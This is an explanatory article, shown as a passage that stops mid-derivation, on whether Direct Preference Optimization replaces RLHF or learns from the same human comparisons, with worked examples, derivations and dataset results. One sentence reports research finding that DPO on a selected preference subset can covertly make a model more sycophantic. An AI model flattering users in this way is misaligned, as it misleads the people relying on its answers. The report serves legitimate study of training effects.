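# Does DPO replace RLHF, or learn from the same human comparisons in another way?

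## How RLHF and DPO each use a pair of compared answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. Chatbot developers use it after pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. A pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can read two answers and pick the better one. RLHF uses many such choices to build a scoring system, then trains the language model to write answers that score well.

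*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a shorter method of the same name, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate scoring system. Following a single choice through both RLHF and DPO helps show whether DPO replaces RLHF or is another way of doing the same thing.

### One comparison

Both methods normally begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the pretrained model to reproduce example answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates why a pretrained model needs further training. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a pretrained Llama 3.1 model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, federal funds for faith-based organizations and the calendar for 2009. *Training language models to follow instructions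 with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts with example answers for this fine-tuning step in building InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became standard.

Supervised fine-tuning produces the starting *policy*. This reinforcement learning term here means the language model, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Developers also keep a frozen copy, the *reference model*, to measure how far later training moves the policy.

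The next step is to collect comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a young man asks for tips for his first ever date, a bicycle ride to the beach the next day. One model's summary mentions a girl he met a few days ago, the beach, and his questions about what to bring and do. Another model's summary leaves out how they met but mentions that this is his first date, that it is tomorrow and that he is nervous. The paper prints the two as sample outputs, not as a labelled pair, but the project's public dataset contains 64,832 choices between two summaries. Labelers had to judge how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can't read it. Suppose a labeler prefers the second summary.

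That choice becomes a *comparison*, or preference pair: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The standard training losses do not use the labeler's reasons or how close the decision was. Labelers can also rank more than two answers at once. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine at a time, and each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs.

### Two-stage RLHF

Accounts of RLHF usually list three steps: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, and then reinforcement learning. Only the last two depend on comparisons, which is why they are together called *two-stage RLHF*.

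In the reward-modelling stage, developers fit an *explicit reward model*. This is a separate network, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new output layer that returns a single number for each answer. To connect those numbers with people's choices, they rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores:

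$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this formula to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. If the reward model gives the preferred beach summary 1.2 and the other 0.4, the gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69 percent chance that a person would choose the same summary as the labeler.

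Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. The loss, averaged over the dataset $D$ of comparisons, is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

For the beach pair, this comes to about 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, it would be about 1.17 and the correction would be larger. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

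Once fitted, the reward model can score any answer, including answers that no person has read. In the reinforcement-learning stage, developers look for a policy $\pi$ whose answers score well without straying too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the log of how many times likelier the policy is to produce an answer than the reference model is, averaged over the policy's own answers. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by a number, $\beta$ (beta). If the policy is twenty times likelier than the reference model to produce a particular summary, the log is about 3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty takes 0.3 off that summary's score. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the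 penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores can be trusted to some extent.

Early RLHF usually used PPO (proximal policy optimization) for this stage. PPO samples answers from the policy, then raises the probability of those that score better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced its main feature, a clipped objective that removes any gain from moving a probability far from its previous value in an update.

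This stage no longer uses the two beach summaries. PPO trains the policy on newly generated summaries, and the labeler's choice affects the policy only through the reward model's scores. InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

### DPO

DPO starts from the same policy, the same frozen reference model and the same labelled pair. Where two-stage RLHF has a reward model's score, DPO has the *implicit reward*, which anyone can compute from the policy and the reference model:

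$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y)$$

Here $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is the policy's probability for the answer divided by the reference model's, and $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

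The loss is low when the preferred answer's probability, relative to the other answer's, is higher under the policy than under the reference model. The next section gives the algebra that justifies the substitution.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance of the labeler's choice is 50 percent. Each update raises the probability of the preferred summary and lowers the probability of the other. The update is stronger when the implicit reward is higher for the summary the labeler rejected. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

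Reaching the 69 percent in the earlier example with $\beta$ at 0.1 requires the odds of the preferred summary against the other to grow about 3,000-fold. Modest changes to individual tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes) can produce this growth, because the probability of a summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Making forty tokens each 22 percent likelier would be enough.

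Beta thus has a slightly different role in the two losses. In two-stage RLHF, it sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. In the DPO loss, which has no separate penalty term, beta sets how far the policy has to move to express a preference of a given strength, and a smaller beta requires a larger move.

Raschka points out in *rlhf vs dpo* that standard DPO is *offline*, meaning the pairs are fixed before training begins and the policy generates no answers during training. PPO is *on-policy* because it learns from answers sampled from the current policy. For the beach pair, DPO trains the policy on the two summaries the labeler read, while PPO trains it on new summaries the labeler never saw.

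### From Atari to chatbots

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings for years before Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up in 2017. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots and chose the better one. The system fitted a reward to their choices and optimized it with reinforcement-learning algorithms older than PPO. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach new behaviors such as a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to language models, for continuing text in a given style and for summarizing. A year later, in experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training.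 InstructGPT extended the method to the wider range of tasks that customers requested, and labelers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and made RLHF widely known. DPO appeared in May 2023, but Lambert recalls that no notable models were trained with it until that autumn, when the developers of Zephyr and Tülu 2 found that it needed a lower learning rate.

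### What "RLHF" and "replace" can mean

Part of the dispute over DPO is about whether the term "RLHF" covers it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used DPO to align its Llama 3 models with human preferences. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, accordingly distinguishes Llama 3 from the model families "that employ RLHF". But Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, which Hugging Face reproduces in *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, lists the training methods as supervised fine-tuning and "reinforcement learning with human feedback".

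RLHF has two established meanings, so DPO can be described as either an alternative to it or a form of it. In the narrow sense, RLHF means a reward model plus reinforcement learning. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) uses this sense and presents DPO as an alternative. In the broad sense, RLHF covers any training on human preferences, and *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) classes DPO as a "reward-free" RLHF method. The title of Lambert's Interconnects essay *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, written at the height of the debate, makes sense only with the broad meaning. In his book, Lambert grants that people apply "RLHF" loosely to several overlapping approaches, and he prefers "preference fine-tuning" for the whole family.

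A developer who switches to DPO has stopped doing RLHF in the narrow sense but not in the wide sense, which includes DPO. Even the narrow sense leaves some cases unclear. For Llama 3, Meta trained a reward model and used it to select answers for supervised fine-tuning, but then ran DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The term "two-stage RLHF" avoids most of this ambiguity because it refers to a procedure.

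Even if we agree on terminology, we still need to ask what, if anything, DPO replaces. It might replace the training procedure, the source of information about what people want, or the objective. The sections below cover each in turn.

There is little to dispute about how DPO training runs. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*, Lambert describes the promise of DPO as no separate reward model, no reinforcement-learning loop, and one loss computed directly on preference pairs.

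Lambert writes that DPO and its relatives solve the same preference-learning problem "with literally the same data". ICLR Blogposts' *RLHF without RL* goes further, arguing that PPO adds no new information about human preferences because the policy itself produces the answers and a model fitted to the old labels scores them. On this view, all the new information was already in the rankings. This argument is persuasive when the compared answers came from the model in training, but a little too strong when they did not. The Reddit data, for example, included summaries written by people, which can contain information the model lacked. DPO still needs a person or a language model to compare the answers.

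Rafailov and colleagues argue that DPO implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms, reward minus a KL penalty. If they are right, DPO changes how a model is trained but not what it is trained to optimize. However, their result is a mathematical one about the best possible policy, and it assumes that human choices follow a model such as Bradley-Terry. Actual training uses a limited set of pairs and an imperfect network, so the two methods can still produce different models even if they share an objective.

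## Why DPO is still learning from preferences

Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective of two-stage RLHF and give a short derivation that justifies replacing a reward model's score with the implicit reward. The derivation also shows which parts of RLHF are removed and which remain.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward $r$. The reinforcement-learning stage looks for the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty. To find it, define a new policy:

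$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

This takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. The results no longer add up to one, so the formula divides them by their sum, $Z(x)$, which is called the partition function. Some rearranging then gives the penalized reward of any policy $\pi$ in terms of $\pi^*$:

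$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Researchers knew this formula before DPO. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior belief and the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence. A smaller $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight.

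$Z(x)$ is difficult to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{188}$ possible answers of forty tokens. Developers can write a formula for the best policy but can't compute it, so two-stage RLHF uses an algorithm such as PPO to approach it by trial and error.

### Solving for the reward

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Let $\rho^*(x,y)$ be the best policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

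$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho^*(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Any reward is thus the implicit reward of its own best policy, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount still contains $Z(x)$, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is in both rewards, so it cancels:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho^*(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho^*(x,y_l)\big)$$

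This expression gives the probability of a human choice without using a reward. Because $\pi^*$ is unknown, DPO substitutes the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The DPO loss is the negative log of that probability, averaged over the dataset.

The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two answers under the Plackett-Luce model, which generalizes Bradley-Terry. Lambert notes that practitioners use that version far less.

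### A worked example with three answers

If a model has only three possible answers to a prompt, we can compute everything by hand. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and beta is 1. People prefer B to each of the other answers 75 percent of the time and split evenly between A and C.

Two-stage RLHF fits the reward model first. Odds of three to one correspond to a score gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.10, so the fitted scores are 0 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C. The best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^0 = 1$, $e^{1.10} = 3$ and $e^0 = 1$, which gives 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. Dividing by their sum, 1.6, gives probabilities of 0.3125, 0.5625 and 0.125.

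DPO never computes those scores. It fits a policy under which the odds of B against A are three times what they were under the reference model, because the implicit rewards then predict a 75 percent preference for B. The reference odds are 0.3 to 0.5, or 0.6, so the new odds must be 1.8. The odds of C against A must stay at 0.4. The only probabilities for A, B and C that satisfy both conditions and add up to one are again 0.3125, 0.5625 and 0.125.

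If every label that involves B is reversed, people reject B 75 percent of the time. In the two-stage calculation, B's factor becomes one third, and the products are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. In DPO, the odds of B against A fall to 0.2. Both methods give final probabilities of 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25.

| Answer | Reference model | People prefer B 75% of the time | People reject B 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
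| A | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5625 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Only the labels changed between the last two columns, and B went from the most likely answer to the least likely. If people had split evenly on all three pairs, neither method would have moved the policy away from the reference model. Both methods also keep the reference model's ratio between A and C. A is 2.5 times as likely as C in every column, because nothing in the labels shifts that ratio.

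The example assumes unlimited labels, a policy that can take any values and perfect optimization. Real training has none of these, and a later section covers the cases where the final policies differ.

### Why dropping the partition function loses nothing

Rafailov and colleagues prove two lemmas and a theorem to show that losing the term nobody can compute is harmless. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. For example, scores of 0, 1.10 and 0 are equivalent to scores of 10, 11.10 and 10.

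The first lemma is that equivalent rewards predict the same human choices. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gaps between scores, so no number of comparisons could distinguish two equivalent sets of scores. The second lemma is that equivalent rewards have the same best policy under the KL penalty. For example, adding 10 to every score multiplies every term in the formula for $\pi^*$ by the same factor, and dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels it. Finding the best policy therefore doesn't require the information that comparisons can't supply.

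Theorem 1 shows that every family of equivalent rewards includes an implicit reward, meaning one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. The proof requires $\beta$ to be positive and the reference model to give every answer a nonzero probability. A further proposition shows that each family has exactly one such reward. In the three-answer example, this reward is −0.47 for A, 0.63 for B and −0.47 for C, which is the reward model's score for each answer minus 0.47, the log of 1.6.

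In theory, DPO therefore doesn't restrict which preferences a model can express. But the theorem covers all possible policies, and a real network can represent only some of them.

### What each update does

The gradient of the loss shows how DPO uses a single label:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

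Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, which cancels the minus sign. The last bracket is therefore the direction of the update, toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. In a real network, the two parts of the update can interfere with each other, and Lambert points out that the probabilities of both answers often fall, with the rejected one falling further.

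The factor $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$ sets the size of the update. It is the probability that the policy, read as a Bradley-Terry model, assigns to the labeler choosing $y_l$, the response they rejected. Once the policy assigns 95 percent probability to the labeler's actual choice, the factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05 and the pair has little further effect. Beta scales the whole expression.

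DPO stops changing the policy when the preference rate it predicts matches the rate in the data. In the example, 75 of the 100 comparisons between A and B favor B and 25 favor A. At the start, every comparison has a weight of 0.5, so the push toward B is 37.5 and the push toward A is 12.5. At the final policy, each comparison favoring B has a weight of 0.25 and each one favoring A has a weight of 0.75, so both pushes equal 18.75 and cancel.

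An explicit reward model behaves in the same way. The gradient of its loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla r(x,y_w)-\nabla r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Like reward model training, DPO weights each update by the probability of the choice the labeler did not make. DPO's update changes the log-probability of an answer, whereas the reward model's changes a score.

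### The argument, premise by premise

With the derivation in hand, the case that DPO is still preference learning can be put in three steps:

1. After supervised fine-tuning, the labelled comparisons are the only new evidence of what people want that either method receives.
2. DPO fits its policy to those labels by maximizing the same likelihood that a reward model maximizes.
3. DPO therefore removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, but it keeps the learning from preferences.

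The obvious challenge to step 1 is that PPO trains on a great deal of material that DPO never sees, including new answers, scores for them and often extra prompts. *RLHF without RL* argued that none of this is new information about human preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the point formal with a theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality. Suppose that $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$. Then $Z$ can't contain more information about $X$ than $Y$ does:

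$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. $X$ is what people want, $Y$ is the labelled comparisons, and $Z$ is the reward model fitted to them. The reward model can lose some of the information the labels contain about what people want, but it can't add to it. The same holds for the scores it later gives to the policy's new answers, since those come one step later in the chain.

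Each label picks one of two answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. The 64,832 choices between Reddit summaries therefore carry at most about 8 kilobytes, and even a reward model with billions of parameters can't extract more than that from them.

The inequality applies only to what comes from the labels. A reward model also uses what its network learned in pretraining, which can matter when the reward model is larger than the policy. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using reward models of two sizes fitted to the same comparisons. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the policy's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 53 to 58 percent. The gain presumably came from the larger network's pretraining, since the labels had not changed. Extra prompts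 also add information beyond the labels, but it is about what users ask, not which answers people prefer.

Step 2 follows almost directly from the derivation. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) describe DPO as a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning that it picks the policy that makes the observed labels most probable. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same solution if the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can represent exactly the same set of rewards, regardless of how many comparisons there are or which answers they include. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the best policy. The solutions match because a maximum-likelihood estimate doesn't depend on how one writes the model, just as a temperature estimated from noisy readings is the same whether one works in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

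Lambert writes that DPO "is learning a reward model at its core", and that people often misunderstand this. In the original code, for example, the function that computes the DPO loss also returns a reward for each answer, which it calculates from the policy and the reference model.

Step 3 matches how several researchers now describe the field. Ivison and colleagues explain in a footnote that they write "learning from preferences" instead of RLHF because the preferences are always there, while the human part and the reinforcement-learning part are sometimes missing. The human part is missing when a language model supplies the labels, which the next section discusses. Han and colleagues observe that the later variants of DPO still rely on pairwise comparisons as their basic signal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes RLHF and DPO as "two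 views of the same preference-to-policy problem".

### What the reference model and the choice of answers contribute

Step 1 gives all the credit to the labels, which is too simple. Part of the result comes from the reference model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the best policy's preference between two answers as a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

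If the reference model favors the rejected answer strongly enough, the final policy will still favor it despite the labels. Suppose the reference probabilities in the example were 0.7 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C. With the original labels, the final policy would be about 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. It would still give A more than twice as often as B, although people prefer B three times out of four. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the reference model does not override the labels in this way (see the later discussion of when the final policies differ).

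The reference model also contains evidence of what people want, because developers usually fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote or selected. This is why step 1 refers to *new* evidence. Sometimes, though, the preference labels have already shaped the reference model before DPO begins. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had no fine-tuned model to start from, so they made a reference model by training on the preferred answer from each pair.

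The choice of answers to compare also matters. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) splits the process that generates preference data into three distributions, one each for prompts, answers and the labels given those answers. Only the third describes what people prefer, but the first two determine which preferences the labels can capture. If the developers in the example had spent their whole budget comparing A with C, the labels would have contained no information about B.

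Han and colleagues measured how much the choice of pairs to label affects DPO. They proved that the gap between a DPO-trained policy and the best policy shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, multiplied by a factor that depends on which pairs people labelled. Using 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data, they trained some models on an arbitrary 50 or 60 percent of the pairs and others on the same number of pairs chosen using that factor. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and the models trained on chosen pairs won more often at every reported setting. In a simulation, comparing the answers that the reference model gives most often did poorly.

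Choosing which preference pairs to train on can also have effects that are hard to see in the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO training on a selected subset of an existing preference dataset can make a model more sycophantic, even though the selected pairs appear unrelated to sycophancy.

These findings require rewording step 1 but do little to weaken it. The evidence is the whole comparison, including the prompt and both answers, and DPO and two-stage RLHF both combine it with the same reference model. RLHF also fits its reward model to the same pairs that DPO uses. Han and colleagues' lower bound on the error applies to any method that estimates the policy from the chosen labels, including DPO. A poor choice of pairs limits both methods, so it is no reason to say that only one of them learns from preferences.

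### The same signal can have different uses

A stronger objection is that all of this can be true and still not settle much. Two methods can learn different amounts from the same labels, just as two students can learn different things from the same textbook.

In an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, Swamy and colleagues trained a policy with ordinary offline DPO and fitted an explicit reward model to the same comparisons, starting both from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from a policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the top and bottom summaries. This online DPO beat the offline version, as judged by GPT-4o. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

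That result is consistent with the data-processing inequality, though it looks like a violation. The inequality limits how much information about people's preferences a model can contain, but a training procedure can use less than what is available, as offline DPO evidently did.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give a more general account in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see every consequence of the data at once and gain nothing from processing it further. Real learners have limited computing power, so processing can make usable the information that was present but out of their reach. Their example is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that reached superhuman strength without learning from human games. The rules already determined which moves were good, but finding them took a lot of computation.

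A reward model and reinforcement learning might help find the best policy from human labels. With three possible answers, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to calculate that policy from the labels. With $10^{188}$ possible answers, finding it is a hard search, and one way to do it is to sample answers and score them. DPO skips that search and relies on the network to generalize from the pairs it was given.

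The argument shows that DPO learns from preferences, and that the reward model and PPO are not a second source of information about them. It doesn't show that a developer can remove those parts without any drawback, although people sometimes draw that broader conclusion.

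## Whether the comparisons have to come from people

In the examples so far, a person chose between two answers. But neither the DPO loss nor the reward-model loss depends on who or what made the choice, so developers can replace the person with a language model or a fixed rule and run either method unchanged.

Replacing human labelers with an AI judge does change which preferences the policy learns. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses separate functions for the probability that a human prefers one answer to another and the probability that an AI judge does. DPO fits whichever function produced the labels. In the earlier three-answer example, if an AI judge chose B over each other answer 60 percent of the time instead of 75, B's share under the final policy would fall from 56 to 39 percent with either method.

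Training on AI labels has its own name, RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), which obscures the fact that it changes the source of the labels and not the objective. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies it this way, more accurately than *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), which describes it as distinct from both RLHF and DPO. DPO never required human labels. According to *DCRM* (2025), a study of how researchers build preference datasets, the original DPO work already used a reward model to order pairs of answers.

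### People, votes and AI judges

Paid annotators produced the comparisons for InstructGPT and for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, volunteers compare answers from two models. Other datasets use votes that people cast for their own reasons. For example, a highly upvoted Reddit comment becomes the preferred answer, and a less popular reply to the same post becomes the rejected one.

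AI judges usually work from written criteria. For UltraFeedback, the best-known dataset of this kind, GPT-4 rated answers from various language models on separate aspects such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Developers then pair the answers and treat the higher-rated one as preferred. Standard DPO ignores how far apart the ratings are, just as it ignores how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds the rating gap to the loss, and its method beat standard DPO on average across three starting models.

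In 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared these sources by running DPO on 14 datasets, each time starting from the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2. They averaged the results over six categories of benchmark, including reasoning, coding, truthfulness and safety. A selection shows the pattern:

| Dataset | Who ordered the pairs | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | – | – | 56.8 |
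| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Website visitors | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | AI judge | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | Public votes | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | People, rating each aspect | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | AI judge | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | AI judge, rating each aspect | 60,908 | 61.0 |

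The AI-labelled datasets did best overall, but this doesn't show that AI judges choose better than people, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and size. AlpacaFarm offers the closest to a matched comparison, and its GPT-4-labelled version scored only 0.7 points higher than the human-labelled one, with twice as many pairs. What the labelers had to judge seems to matter too. HelpSteer's annotators rated each aspect of an answer separately, and its 9,270 pairs did about as well as the 158,530 in HH-RLHF. With UltraFeedback, averaging the separate ratings gave 61.0, while using GPT-4's single overall rating gave 60.3.

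The Chatbot Arena result shows that human labels can make a model worse by the developers' standards. Safety scores fell from 91.8 to 58.1, and Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers.

### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

A fairer test keeps the prompts and answers fixed and changes only the labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) did this with HH-RLHF, using labels from a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations. In a small human evaluation, DPO with the machine labels did worse than DPO with the original 50,000 human labels, but clearly better than DPO with random labels. A related method, IPO, did better with the machine labels than with the human ones. DPO was the most sensitive to label noise of the methods tested, so a weak labeler may hurt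 its results more than theirs.

Capable language models are better labelers than that classifier. According to the economics survey, early RLAIF research reported that AI labels worked as well as human labels on summarization and dialogue. More recent work tends to combine the two, because AI labels are cheap and human labels show where the AI is wrong.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, have a language model label every pair, then fit a reward model to those labels. They sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. The labels it strongly agrees with are usually right. They automatically reverse the labels it disagrees with very strongly, and send people the doubtful pairs in between. After several rounds on HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries, the labels were about as accurate as a full set of human annotations but took only 6 to 7 percent of the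 human work. Models trained with DPO on the resulting data outperformed models trained on the fully human-labelled data.

Xia and colleagues correct the loss instead of the labels. They take a small set of $n$ human-labelled pairs, have the AI judge label them as well, and measure how far the DPO loss $\ell_i$ on each pair differs between the two labels. They then subtract the average difference from the loss on the large AI-labelled set:

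$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\big]$$

The weight $w_i$ adjusts for the fact that a different model wrote the human-labelled answers. If the judge always agrees with people, the correction is zero. If it tends to choose longer answers than people do, the correction offsets that tendency. Mixing a few human labels into a large AI-labelled set doesn't offset it, because the AI labels outnumber them. In tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, the corrected method performed nearly as well as training on all the available clean labels, though a model supplied those labels where no human ones existed.

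In both methods, human labels are the standard that AI labels should meet. The evidence suggests that a developer can meet that standard with far fewer human labels than InstructGPT-style training used, at least for summaries and general dialogue.

### Pairs made by a rule

A developer can also label one answer in each pair as preferred without anyone comparing the two. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, 2025) had a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer the same prompts, and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. They used these pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned model about as capable as the larger of the two. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training the same model on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models for the answers and about $10,000 of GPT-4o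 labelling, raised its average to 63.0.

Geng and colleagues then had GPT-4o relabel their pairs. Its labels matched the size rule 80.5 percent of the time, and training on them gave a score of 62.9. So changing the labeler while keeping the same answers made little difference. But these pairs had a built-in quality gap, so they were probably easier to judge than two answers from equally good models.

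A simpler experiment from the same paper helps explain how a model can improve by learning from answers no better than its own. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, since the model imitated them. DPO on pairs where the answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost unchanged.

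The derivation in the previous section predicts this. Suppose that model $C$ writes every preferred answer and model $R$ writes every rejected one. Given two answers in random order, the chance that $y_1$ is the one from $C$ is

$$P(y_1 \text{ came from } C) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1\mid x)}{p_R(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2\mid x)}{p_R(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

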